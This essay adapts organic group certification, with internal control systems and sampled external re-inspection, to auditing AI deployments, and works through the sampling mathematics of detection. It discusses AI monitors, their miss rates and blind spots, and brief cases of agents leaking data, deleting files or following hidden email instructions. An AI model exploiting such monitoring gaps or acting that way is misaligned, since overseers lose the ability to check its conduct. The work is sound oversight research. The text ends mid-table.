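# Internal monitoring and sampled external audits for large AI deployments

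## How group certification works and what it would mean for AI

Group certification puts many producers under one certificate. The group runs an internal control system, with its own staff, records, checks and sanctions, to keep every member within the rules, and it inspects each member at least once a year. An outside certifier examines that system and visits a sample of members to check the group's findings. Organic farming associations and certifiers devised the method for smallholders who grew coffee and cocoa, and it has since become the usual way for small organic farms to reach export markets.

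Group certification is relevant to AI because one company can run thousands of AI deployments, too many for an external auditor to examine closely. Each deployment is a model set up for a particular use, such as answering customers, writing software or paying invoices, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. An external auditor, meaning a body outside the company that examines its controls, has time to study only a few of them in depth, for example forty out of four thousand. Either the audit must grow with the number of deployments, or somebody inside the company must do most of the checking while the auditor tests whether that checking can be trusted. Farming adopted the second approach some forty years ago.

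### How farming came to it

*Group Certification* (Meinshausen, Richter and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Swiss research institute FiBL, traces the method to the 1980s, when organic associations and certifiers wanted to certify coffee and cocoa cooperatives in low-income countries. The members farmed a few acres each, often in remote places, and many could not read. Individual certificates would have cost them too much, and most could not have handled the paperwork. IFOAM, the international federation of organic movements, argued in its 2003 position to the EU, *Smallholder Group Certification for Organic Production & Processing*, that European rules required a yearly visit to every producer, while most developing countries had no certifiers of their own. Each smallholder would have had to pay for a foreign inspector's trip.

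At first, certifiers disagreed about what an internal control system should contain. They could not easily accept each other's certificates, and some groups paid for certification two or three times. IFOAM published common criteria in 1994 and refined them in workshops between 2001 and 2003. By IFOAM's account, the EU then accepted group certification on essentially those terms.

Group certification was more contested in the United States. In 2006 an administrator at the US Department of Agriculture decided that a certifier who inspected only a percentage of a group's producers was not following the organic rules. The department's advisory board on organic standards said in 2008 that an internal control system, with added safeguards, could reduce the need for outside inspection of each site, and in 2011 the department told certifiers to use the board's recommendations. Any AI version would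 face the same dispute over whether a check by the auditee (the organisation under audit) can ever replace a check by an outsider.

Meinshausen and colleagues estimated that in 2019 there were about 2.6 million organic producers in some 5,900 groups across 58 countries, very roughly 80 per cent of all organic producers. These figures are uncertain because the large certifiers shared little data and public databases do not identify groups, so they rest largely on one expert's country-by-country estimates. India has about 3,500 of the groups, partly because its rules limit a group to 500 farmers, so an exporter with more suppliers has to run several. In Africa, groups of more than 10,000 farmers are not unusual, and the largest group the study confirmed had 80,000 farms.

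That spread is good evidence that groups can operate the system and that buyers accept the result, but much weaker evidence that the farms follow the rules. According to the same paper, the method's success in securing compliance remains largely unstudied, and some of the experts interviewed for it described fraud in certified groups.

### One certification year

Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/848* (2018), the EU's current organic law, group certification starts with a list of member farmers. *Training Handbook on the New EU Organic Regulation for Producer Groups* (Rudolph, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2023) describes the list, which records each farmer's land, its location, the crops and expected harvest, and the dates of the last internal and external inspections with the inspectors' names. A new farmer joins the list only after a preliminary visit, an eligibility check, a signed agreement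 and a full internal inspection. In the agreement, the farmer promises to follow the production rules, open all land and records to inspectors, accept sanctions, and report any suspected breach immediately.

An internal inspector then visits every farm at least once a year. The inspector interviews the farmer, walks the fields, checks what the farmer has been using and storing, and records when the visit began and ended. Both sign the report. Inspectors declare their family and business ties every year so that the system's manager can keep them away from relatives' farms, and the manager may not also serve as an inspector. Rudolph and colleagues advise groups to vary the timing of visits, leave some unannounced, and finish them all before harvest so that the buying staff know whose crop they may accept.

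The group can also check farmers without visiting them, by multiplying the area of each plot by the typical yield and comparing the result with what the farmer delivers. A farmer who delivers far more coffee than the trees could bear has probably mixed in a neighbour's uncertified crop.

When an inspector finds a breach, the manager of the internal control system decides what follows. The farmer may have to correct the fault, keep the affected crop off the organic market, restart the conversion period that land must go through before it counts as organic, or leave the group. The manager must also notify the certifier immediately of any suspected major breach and any suspension, so the certifier learns of these problems between its own visits if the group reports them honestly.

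The certifier visits at least once a year. Under IFOAM's accreditation rules, which Meinshausen and colleagues reproduce, it mainly checks the internal control system: whether the internal inspections took place, whether somebody acted on the findings, whether new members were admitted through the proper steps, and whether farmers understand the standard. The certifier also accompanies an internal inspector on at least one visit to watch how the work is done. It then re-inspects some of the farms that the internal control system has already checked, bringing the internal report to each one. It chooses these farms partly at random and partly by risk, and their number is traditionally about the square root of the number of members.

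Comparing the certifier's findings with the internal inspector's matters more than counting bad farms. If the certifier finds a forbidden pesticide on a farm, but the internal inspector had already recorded it and the group had barred the crop, the system worked. If the inspector had reported the farm clean, the finding casts doubt on all of that inspector's other clean reports, and perhaps on the whole system. IFOAM's rules therefore impose a group sanction, a penalty on all the members together, when the system fails to detect breaches or act on them. If the failure is systematic, the group loses its certificate.

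In practice, certifiers apply the rule less strictly. Several experts interviewed by Meinshausen and colleagues said that certifiers hesitate to punish an entire group and tend to treat a breach as one farmer's lapse. Meinshausen and colleagues add that a very large group may come to seem too big to fail.

### Who may form a group, and why

Because members must farm in similar ways, the group can use a single internal standard, inspection form and training course, and a certifier who visits thirty farms learns something about the others. The farms must also be near one another, which makes them easier for inspectors to reach and lets inspectors compare neighbouring fields. The experts in the 2019 study saw both conditions more as aids to running an effective system than as safeguards in themselves.

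Group certification also depends on joint marketing. The group sells the certified crop, and a member cannot use the certificate to sell alone. The group can therefore weigh all the certified produce and compare it with the expected harvest. Several experts told Meinshausen and colleagues that without joint sales the group's operator would have no reason to pay for inspectors, training and the certifier's fee. A farmer who belongs to two groups can sell the same certified quantity twice, so EU law allows each farmer to join only one group per product. *Regulation (EU) 2018/848* also bars a member from holding an individual certificate for anything that the group's certificate covers.

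The group must also be a single legal body, so that it can hold the certificate, sign the agreements and bear any sanction. This has been the disruptive condition. Meinshausen, Rudolph and colleagues (2023), in the introductory part of the same training handbook, expect most existing groups to need new legal entities, because the EU now requires a body of eligible farmers only, whereas many groups consisted of farmers under contract to a trader who held the certificate.

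The EU limits the size of both member farms and groups. A farm with more than five hectares can join a group only if its organic turnover is no more than €25,000 a year, with some variations for greenhouses and grassland. Larger farms can usually afford their own certificates, and a breach on one affects far more produce. An EU group may have no more than 2,000 members, while IFOAM asks that a group be large enough to pay for a working control system. Caps on group size can make the whole system harder to follow. In India, for example, two neighbours who supply the same exporter may belong to different groups.

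The EU's conditions may soon change. The European Commission proposed simpler rules for groups in December 2025 (FiBL, *New guidance on EU Organic Regulation for non-EU operators and groups*). The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on 20 October 2026 that includes a revised article on groups (Fair Trade Advocacy Office, *Organic Regulation deal gives certainty to Fair Trade producers*, 2026). Parliament approved the revision on 24 November, but as of that day the Council had not yet endorsed it (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens organic logo rules for imports, doubles exemptions for small sellers*, 2026).

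### Carrying the design over to AI

As of December 2026, no scheme appears to certify AI deployments in this way, and no published trial of one is known. AI companies monitor their own systems, and some admit outside reviewers, but nobody seems to have combined the two under one certificate with a re-inspected sample. The proposal below adapts a method from farming, and farmers' experience cannot show that it would work for AI.

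Applying group certification to AI first requires deciding what counts as a member. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and a deployment may run many at once. A session is one stretch of an agent's work, from taking on a task to finishing or abandoning it. A customer-service deployment might run two hundred instances on a busy afternoon and handle tens of thousands of sessions in a week.

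The best counterpart to the farm is the deployment, because it lasts, its permissions are on record, and a team is responsible for it. Instances start and stop within minutes, so a register of them would be out of date almost immediately. Violations happen in individual sessions, however, much as a farmer sprays one field on one day, so an auditor would probably sample deployments first and then sessions within each. Either could be called the sampling unit, so an audit of "two hundred units" could mean two hundred deployments or two hundred sessions from a single deployment, which would support very different conclusions.

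| Farming | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Member farm | Deployment |
| Group | Similar deployments that one company runs |
| Internal control system | The company's register of deployments, its monitors, its human reviewers and its power to suspend |
| Internal inspector | Monitor: an automated system, often itself an AI model, that reviews what agents do and flags suspect activity |
| Certifier | External auditor |
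| Re-inspection | The auditor's own examination of work that the monitor has already reviewed |
| Certificate | One statement that all the listed deployments fall under a working control system and a stated set of rules |
| Sanction on a member | Suspension of a deployment, or removal of its permissions |
| Group sanction | Loss of the certificate for every deployment |

Re-inspection is the part of group certification that carries over most directly to AI. The auditor would examine sessions that the monitor had passed as clean to estimate the monitor's miss rate, the share of real violations that it fails to flag. This is different from the detection probability, the chance that the audit finds at least one violation, which depends on how many violations exist, how many units the auditor draws and how well the auditor examines each.

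Only some of the entry conditions for farm groups apply to AI deployments. Requiring similar production would mean putting an agent that drafts advertisements and one that moves money in separate groups, since they break different rules and a clean record for one is little evidence about the other. The treatment of large farms suggests that a deployment that controls something critical should have its own audit, even if the sampled deployments do well. Requiring members to be near each other loses most of its purpose when a reviewer can open any record remotely. The company already serves as the single legal body.

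Joint marketing is the part of group certification that would be hardest to replace for AI. Farmers accept inspection because the certificate lets them sell at a better price, and the group polices its members because its own sales depend on the certificate. Operators of AI deployments would need a similar incentive, perhaps from customers, insurers or regulators who insist on certification. Without one, the threat to withdraw a certificate would have little effect.

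AI deployments also differ from farmers as group members. A farmer signs an agreement, learns from training and loses income if expelled. Suspending a deployment hurts the team that built it and the company that earns from it, so any deterrent has to influence those people. The closest farming precedent is a group in which an exporter runs the internal control system for its contracted growers. The exporter, like an AI company, profits when what it inspects is approved.

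Deployments of the same AI model are less independent of one another than farms are. A pest or a weak internal inspector can affect many farms at once, but each farmer still decides separately whether to spray. Instances of one model share its weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how it behaves. If four thousand deployments run on the same model, a flaw in that model may be in all of them, so finding it once can reveal a problem in thousands of deployments. But if the flaw appears only under rare conditions, a clean sample may mean only that no deployment in it met those conditions, and every deployment may still have the flaw. A monitor built on the same model might also miss it. Deployments still differ in their instructions, tools and permissions, so checking one can never clear the rest.

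The other difference is that software can log all its work, whereas an outside inspector sees a farm on one day. Internal farm inspections often cluster just before the certifier's visit, which tends to fall shortly before harvest, and Meinshausen and colleagues warn that inspections timed this way can miss what happens at planting or after harvest. An auditor with complete logs could check any hour of the past year, so the company could not prepare for the visit in the same way. But the company keeps the logs itself. A certifier who distrusts a farmer's notebook can have a leaf tested for pesticide. An AI auditor needs a comparable way to establish that the logs are complete and unaltered before relying on a sample of them.

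## The mathematics of finding violations in a sample

Suppose a company runs 10,000 deployments and an external auditor has time to inspect 100 of them, chosen at random. Assume for now that an inspection never misses a violation.

### The chance of drawing a violator

The easiest way to calculate the detection probability is to subtract the chance that the audit finds nothing from one. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 deployments, or 1 per cent, violate the rules. The first deployment the auditor draws is clean with probability 9,900/10,000. If it is clean, 9,899 of the remaining 9,999 deployments are clean, so the second is clean with probability 9,899/9,999. Multiplying 100 such fractions, one for each deployment drawn, gives a 36.4 per cent chance that the whole sample is clean. The audit therefore has a 63.6 per cent chance of finding at least one violator.

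For a company with N deployments, of which V violate the rules, and an auditor who draws n, the general formula is:

Detection probability = 1 − C(N − V, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the number of possible samples with no violator divided by the number of all possible samples. This formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which applies whenever an inspector draws units from a finite group and does not put them back.

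A simpler formula is usually close enough. Taking a few deployments out of 10,000 hardly changes the mix of those that remain, so every draw has nearly the same chance p of hitting a violator, where p is V divided by N. The chance of n clean draws in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and:

Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent and n at 100, the simpler formula gives 63.4 per cent, almost the same as the exact answer. Border inspectors use both formulas when they check shipments of fruit, plants and timber for pests. Their standard, the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), allows the simpler formula when the sample is less than 5 per cent of the shipment.

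Now suppose only one of the 10,000 deployments violates the rules, but it is dangerous. The exact formula reduces to n/N, so the auditor's 100 inspections have a 1 per cent chance of including it. A 95 per cent chance would take 9,500 inspections. If the auditor drew a fresh random sample of 100 every year, the chance of having inspected the dangerous deployment at least once would still be below 10 per cent after ten years.

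### Why the number inspected matters more than the share

According to The Organic Standard's *Towards uniformity in smallholder group certification* (2001), a statistician named Norell concluded that a sample need not grow in proportion to the group, because the chance of finding a violating farmer depends essentially on the number of farmers inspected. Norell, of the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, calculated that chance for groups of 1,000 and 15,000 at the request of the Swedish certifier KRAV. People often assume that a bigger group needs a proportionally bigger sample, and in 2001 most of the authorities that oversaw organic imports wanted certifiers to re-inspect at least 10 per cent of a group's farmers. Some EU officials favoured 15 or even 25 per cent.

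The exact formula gives nearly the same result for his two group sizes. If 3 per cent of the farmers are in breach, 100 visits have a 96.0 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in the group of 1,000 and a 95.3 per cent chance in the group of 15,000, even though the visits cover a tenth of the smaller group and less than a hundredth of the larger one. Each visit has about a 3 per cent chance of finding a violator in either group, however many farms go unvisited.

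Inspecting a fixed percentage therefore checks too few items in small groups and more than necessary in large ones. IPPC compares the two approaches for shipments in which 10 per cent of the units carry a pest. Inspecting 2 per cent of the units finds the pest with probability 19 per cent in a shipment of 100, 88 per cent in a shipment of 1,000 and 99.8 per cent in a shipment of 3,000. Inspecting 25 to 29 units finds it with a probability of about 95 per cent in all three.

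Solving the simpler formula for n gives the number of inspections needed for a chosen detection probability. For 95 per cent, n is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. The table shows the resulting sample sizes, with IPPC's exact figures for smaller populations.

| Share violating | 1,000 deployments | 10,000 deployments | Very large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| 1% | 258 | 294 | 299 |
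| 0.1% | 950 | 2,588 | 2,995 |

Across each row of the table, population size has little effect on the number of inspections needed until violations become rare. Down each column, each tenfold fall in the violation rate requires about ten times as many inspections if the population is large.

Norell's conclusion depends on violations being a fixed proportion of the group. If their number is fixed instead, the chance of finding one depends heavily on the share inspected. With ten violators among 1,000 deployments, 100 inspections have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. With ten among 10,000, the chance is about 10 per cent. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, therefore work from the share inspected. They calculate that a 10 per cent sample has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one bad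 item if there are fifty, but a 10 per cent chance if there is only one.

The right assumption for AI depends on where the violations come from. If each team that sets up a deployment has some chance of giving it too many permissions, the number of violations will grow with the number of deployments, and an auditor can inspect about the same number at a large company as at a small one. If the concern is that an attacker has taken over a single deployment, each deployment the company adds makes the compromised one harder to find.

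### What a clean sample proves

If an auditor inspects 100 of 10,000 deployments and finds no violations, a high violation rate is unlikely, but some of the deployments may still have violations. The auditor can estimate how high the rate, p, could still be by setting the chance of finding no violations in a sample of n deployments, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5 per cent and solving for p. The answer is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of operations. They credited the formula to Hanley and gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

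For the auditor, the upper limit on the violation rate is 3/100, or 3 per cent, so the clean sample is compatible with nearly 300 violating deployments among the 10,000. The limit has 95 per cent confidence, which means that if the true rate were above 3 per cent, fewer than one audit in twenty would come out clean. This differs from a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3 per cent, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the audit.

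*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests, in which evaluators send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If none of 520 prompts produces one, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still pass such a test 59 per cent of the time, and one that does so once in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time.

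Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's opinion. Suppose the evaluator is unsure whether a model's rate of harm is 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. A clean run of 520 prompts is about fourteen times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. Between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same clean run is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate and provides almost no evidence for either. Kaur concludes that, for the rarest harms, clean results from a test of any practical size could not provide enough evidence on their own, and that evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence.

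The limit also applies only to the population that was sampled. When Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another much more than they resembled the queries. An auditor who draws sessions from the logs of real work avoids this problem, but the result covers only past sessions. A new model version or a changed instruction creates a system that nobody has sampled. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) therefore proposes tying each audit result to one exact configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools and memory, and giving it an expiry date.

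### Inspections that miss violations

Drawing a violating deployment is only useful if the auditor recognises the violation. Let d be the probability that an inspection recognises a violation that is present. A random draw then leads to a finding only if the deployment violates the rules, which has probability p, and the auditor notices, which has probability d. The formula is the same as before, with p × d in place of p:

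Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

If the auditor recognises only half of the violations, 100 inspections of a population with a 1 per cent violation rate have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one, instead of 63 per cent. The chance of finding the single dangerous deployment falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The rule of three becomes 3/(n × d), where n is the number of inspections and d is the share of violations the auditor recognises, so 100 clean inspections are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 6 per cent.

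IPPC advises inspectors not to assume that d is 100 per cent, because some pests are hard to see, some infected plants show no symptoms, and people make mistakes. With d at 80 per cent, the sample sizes needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection in a large shipment rise from 59 to 74, from 299 to 373, and from 2,995 to 3,744.

Researchers have measured d for some AI systems that read records of other AI systems' work. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners, which are AI models instructed to read transcripts of agents taking tests and flag flaws in the tests. They calculated that, to rule out a flaw rate of 5 per cent or more, people who recognise 80 per cent of flaws would have to read about 75 clean transcripts, and scanners that recognise half would have to read about 120.

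The scanners' measured detection rates varied far more than those two assumptions suggest. A scanner running on GPT-5.4 caught 93 per cent of the cases in which an agent could pass a test by guessing. One running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17 per cent of the cases in which broken tools had spoiled a test, although that estimate rests on few cases and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 46 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both. At a detection rate of 93 per cent, an auditor needs 63 clean transcripts to rule out a 5 per cent flaw rate, while at 17 per cent the auditor needs about 350. An auditor therefore has to know d to work out what flaw rate a clean sample rules out.

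An average value of d can also hide a blind spot. Suppose an auditor always notices when an agent deletes files without permission but never notices when it leaks customer data. If the two violations are equally common, d is 50 per cent. The formula correctly gives the auditor's chance of finding some violation, but no number of extra inspections will uncover a leak. Extra inspections make up only for random mistakes, so detecting leaks requires a different method of inspection.

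False alarms create extra work too. Mohl and colleagues found that their scanners often flagged transcripts in which human reviewers saw no violation. The detection formula assumes somebody checks each flag before it counts as a finding.

### Sessions from the same deployment

The formulas so far treat each inspection as independent evidence. That is reasonable for deployments drawn at random, but much less so for sessions, because sessions from one deployment share its instructions, tools and permissions. If the first hundred sessions in a deployment are clean, the next hundred probably will be too, and reading them reveals little about the company's other deployments.

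Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, usually written ρ. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, ρ is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between clusters, which here means differences between deployments. If sessions from one deployment are no more alike than sessions from different ones, ρ is 0. If all the sessions in a deployment turn out the same way, ρ is 1. With m sessions from each deployment, the design effect is:

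Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, used 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt, and ρ was 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were as informative as about 407 independent ones.

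Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for violations in AI deployments, but the 0.258 from that study can illustrate the effect. At that value, 1,000 sessions from a single deployment would give an auditor about as much evidence about the company's deployments in general as four independent sessions. Ten sessions from each of 100 deployments would be equivalent to about 300. Reading more sessions from the single deployment would hardly help, because its effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for people's ratings of AI answers, where more ratings from one correlated cluster eventually become nearly redundant.

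The design effect describes how precisely a sample estimates an average. Kaur calls it a rough guide to the chance of finding at least one violation, and recommends modelling the clusters directly. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of deployments are faulty, that a faulty deployment misbehaves in 2 per cent of its sessions, and that the auditor recognises every violation in the sessions read. Reading m sessions from a faulty deployment then reveals the fault with probability 1 − 0.98ᵐ. This probability serves as d, because the auditor inspects a deployment by sampling its sessions. The table shows what an auditor could achieve by reading 1,000 sessions in total.

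| Deployments drawn | Sessions read from each | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 18% |

Spreading the work over more deployments always helps, but the last step adds very little. Each new deployment also takes the auditor time, because somebody must learn what it is for and what it may do before judging whether a session broke the rules. A hundred deployments with ten sessions each would therefore probably be the better plan. Its 17 per cent is still far below the 63 per cent calculated earlier for 100 deployments, which assumed that the auditor would discover any fault in each one. To come close to 63 per cent, the auditor would need to read about 150 sessions from each deployment, or 15,000 altogether.

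Plant inspectors face a milder version of this problem when pests gather in a few boxes. The IPPC says clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation, though the effect is small in most shipments. It tells inspectors to choose units that are independent of each other. The unit might be a single plant for a pest that hardly moves, or a whole carton for one that moves about.

An AI audit needs an equally clear choice of sampling unit, and published safety results sometimes leave it unclear. Kaur cites the report Anthropic published with Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts and found that four led to a response worse than a standard refusal, which implies a rate between 0.3 and 3.1 per cent of prompts. But it collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate per response matters most to users, because they receive individual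 responses.

The same confusion can arise when a person tests a system by hand. If an expert tries a hundred attacks on a deployment, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial would have to start fresh with another operator, or at least with nothing carried over from the first.

### Faults in the shared model and faults in one setup

Many deployments run on the same model, so a fault in the model can appear in any of them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o because it had made ChatGPT too flattering and too ready to agree with users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). An auditor could have come across such a fault without a carefully designed sample. If a fault appears in 2 per cent of sessions regardless of the deployment, a sample of 149 sessions from anywhere in the company has a 95 per cent chance of including it. Recognising the fault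 is harder, since an agreeable answer may look normal on its own.

Other faults affect only part of a service. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs reduced the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as saying that the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a third-party summary of the company's account, reports that this bug affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent at its worst. The peak was 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock platform, and the figure stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

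A random sample of 300 requests taken at the overall peak would almost certainly have included a misrouted one. A sample of the same size from Bedrock at its peak would have had a 42 per cent chance of including one, and a sample from Vertex AI at most about a 1 in 800 chance. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Three hundred requests from one user would therefore have been much weaker evidence than 300 from different users.

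A fault that depends on one customer's setup is even harder to find. For example, an agent might leak data only when a particular customer's database returns an error, or follow hidden instructions only because that customer lets it read outside email. A random sample of 100 out of 10,000 deployments would miss that customer 99% of the time, and the other 9,999 deployments could pass every test.

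Even when a sample includes the affected cases, a good overall result can hide them. deVadoss considers an auditor who checks 400 tasks and certifies a system if no more than 11 fail, a result that supports the claim that its failure rate is below 5 per cent. In his example, the system fails 15 per cent of the time on a group that makes up 1 per cent of tasks, and 2 per cent of the time on the rest. It has an 85 per cent chance of passing, although its failure rate for that group is three times the permitted rate.

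The audit misses the problem because a sample of 400 contains, on average, only four tasks from the group. deVadoss calculates that the auditor needs 312 of the group's tasks to have a good chance of certifying the group when it is acceptable. Collecting that many by sampling all tasks in proportion would take 31,200 checks, but an auditor who knows about the group in advance can draw the 312 from it directly.

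### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In a simple random sample, every deployment has the same chance of selection. Auditors can use the sample to make an estimate for the whole company and to calculate how uncertain that estimate is. A systematic sample, such as every hundredth deployment on a list from a random starting point, usually works too, but it can mislead if the list has a regular pattern. For instance, an auditor who read the log at the same hour every night might see only backup jobs.

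Stratified sampling divides the deployments into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each. IPPC considers this almost always more accurate than simple random sampling where inspectors can manage it, especially when infestation varies within a shipment. For AI, auditors might define the strata by what the deployments are allowed to do, the platform they run on or the month of their sessions.

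In risk-based selection, the auditor inspects the deployments most likely to violate the rules. This is often the best way to find a violation, and IPPC accepts it when that is the only aim. The results can't be used to estimate how common violations are across all deployments, because the inspected deployments differ from the rest. Finding faults in half of them may show only that the auditor chose well, and even if the auditor finds none, the rest could still contain faults of a kind that nobody expected.

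Suppose 500 of the 10,000 deployments can move money, and 50 of the company's 100 violators are among them. A simple random sample of 100 deployments finds at least one violator with probability 63 per cent, as before. If the auditor instead draws 50 at random from the 500 and 50 at random from the other 9,500, the probability rises above 99 per cent. This design samples the riskier deployments more heavily, and the auditor can still estimate the overall violation rate because every deployment has a known chance of selection.

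The estimate must allow for those unequal chances. Suppose the auditor finds five violators among the 50 inspected deployments that can move money and one among the other 50. Each inspected deployment in the first stratum represents ten deployments, and each in the second represents 190. The estimated total is therefore 5 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 240 violators, or 2.4 per cent of all deployments, compared with 6 per cent of those inspected. The estimate is rough because 190 of the 240 come from a single finding. Mohl and colleagues used the same kind of weighting after deliberately choosing extra transcripts that their scanners had flagged, and an auditor could use it to estimate what a company's monitor misses.

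Farm certifiers choose their re-inspections partly at random and partly by risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recommends a similar mixture for checking whether researchers at AI companies understand the work that AI does for them. Auditors would choose some projects by judgement or risk and others at random, keeping a random or stratified portion to follow trends. In any such mixture, the auditor has to report the two portions separately, because only the randomly drawn portion supports an estimate for the whole company.

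Random selection also loses its value if the auditee can repeat the draw in secret. Karamuk and colleagues consider an owner of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, who must reveal a random 100. A single draw misses all ten bad items with probability 35 per cent. If the owner secretly makes five draws and shows only the most favourable, the probability of showing a sample with no bad items rises to 88 per cent. They propose fixing the list of items before anyone can know which random numbers will select the sample, and allowing only one draw. IPPC likewise forbids inspectors to resample a shipment in the hope of a different result.

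Risk-based selection is most useful for finding a single dangerous deployment, which a random sample of 100 has only a 1 per cent chance of including. An auditor may have good reason to think that the deployment is one of 200 with access to a critical system. If so, and the auditor is right, inspecting 100 of those raises the chance to 50 per cent, and inspecting all 200 ensures that the auditor at least looks at it. If the deployment is not among the 200, the chance is zero.

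## Sample sizes in certification and inspection rules

Certifiers of farm groups commonly visit about as many farms as the square root of the group's size. An external auditor who followed the same rule would inspect 100 of a company's 10,000 deployments. That sample would probably include a violator if 1 per cent of the deployments broke the rules, but would almost certainly miss a lone violator. US and EU organic rules require larger samples, and nuclear inspectors calculate theirs differently.

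### Where the square root came from

The square-root rule comes from the certification of companies with many similar sites, such as bank branches or franchise shops. The International Accreditation Forum, whose members approve and oversee certifiers, sets minimum samples for these companies in its mandatory document on multi-site organisations, IAF (2023). For a company with N sites, the certifier must visit at least:

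- √N sites at the first audit
- 0.6 × √N sites at each yearly surveillance audit after that
- √N sites when the certificate comes up for renewal, or 0.8 × √N if the company's management system has proved effective

Certifiers round each result up. A bank with 400 branches would have 20 visits in the initial audit, 12 in each surveillance year, and 16 or 20 at renewal. These figures come from the June 2023 version, and IAF issued a third edition that October. The document calls for "adequate confidence" at a practical cost but does not specify a detection probability.

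The coefficients are much older than the 2023 text. They were already in earlier IAF guidance in 2001, when Michiel Schoenmakers of the Dutch firm Agro Eco applied them to farmers in The Organic Standard. In his table, a first audit would cover 16 of 250 farmers (about 6 per cent) or 158 of 25,000 (0.6 per cent). A French proposal of the time set the sample at 25 to 30 per cent, chosen so that an outside inspector reached every farmer within four years. European accreditation guidance from EA later applied the multi-site principles to producer groups.

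The IAF sampling rule suits bank branches better than farm groups. It allows sampling only where the sites do very similar work and a central office can order corrections at any of them. Certifiers may not use it for independent organisations that another body has gathered under one management system. Farmers are independent businesses, although their agreements with the group give its managers some authority over them.

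AI deployments are a better fit in one respect, because the company that runs them can change or stop any of them. It is less certain that their work is similar enough for sampling. Where sites differ too much, IAF requires auditors to visit every site at the first audit and at renewal, and 30 per cent of sites in each year between. The IAF document was also not written with software in mind. Under its rules for calculating audit time, an online workplace counts as a single site, so on a literal reading thousands of deployments might count as one.

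### The variants now in use

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which sets the main certification standard for palm oil, starts from a sample size of 0.8 × √N. Group schemes also commonly multiply the sample size by 1.2 for medium-risk groups and by 1.4 for high-risk groups.

Those multipliers make more sense as a way of settling doubt than as an application of the detection formula. A certifier with good reason to distrust a group needs more clean visits before believing that it is sound. The detection formula, by contrast, gives a smaller sample when violations are common. In a large group, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violator takes 149 visits if 2 per cent of farmers break the rules, but only 49 if 6 per cent do.

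To make this reasoning more rigorous, Schoenmakers proposed scoring each group on factors such as whether farmers could explain the rules, whether nearby shops sold pesticides, and whether field staff supervised their own relatives. The best score would imply that at most 2 per cent of farmers were breaking the rules, and the worst that up to 6 per cent were. The certifier would then calculate the sample size from that rate and the quality of the internal control system. He called the 2 and 6 per cent figures "highly arbitrary" and asked inspectors for better evidence. The schemes kept using the simple multipliers instead of his method.

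The US Department of Agriculture added group certification to its organic regulations in a rule published in January 2023 and applied from March 2024 (USDA 2023). The certifier must inspect 1.4 × √N of a group's N members or 2 per cent of them, whichever is higher. It must also inspect every member it considers high-risk and at least one member in each of the group's production units. Both formulas give 98 inspections for a group of 4,900 members, and the 2 per cent figure is higher for larger groups. The rule in effect treats every group as high-risk, because 1.4 is the usual multiplier for high risk.

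The EU requires certifiers to re-inspect 5 per cent of a group's members each year, and never fewer than ten. A group may have no more than 2,000 members, so the largest receives 100 visits. The cap is meant to keep internal control systems efficient and affordable enough to ensure that every member complies, according to a recital in the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Under another regulation on EUR-Lex, the group rules also apply to farmers outside the EU who export to it, so an organisation of 50,000 coffee growers would have to split into at least 25 groups.

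The table shows the minimum number of outside visits under each rule.

| Rule | 100 members | 2,000 members | 50,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
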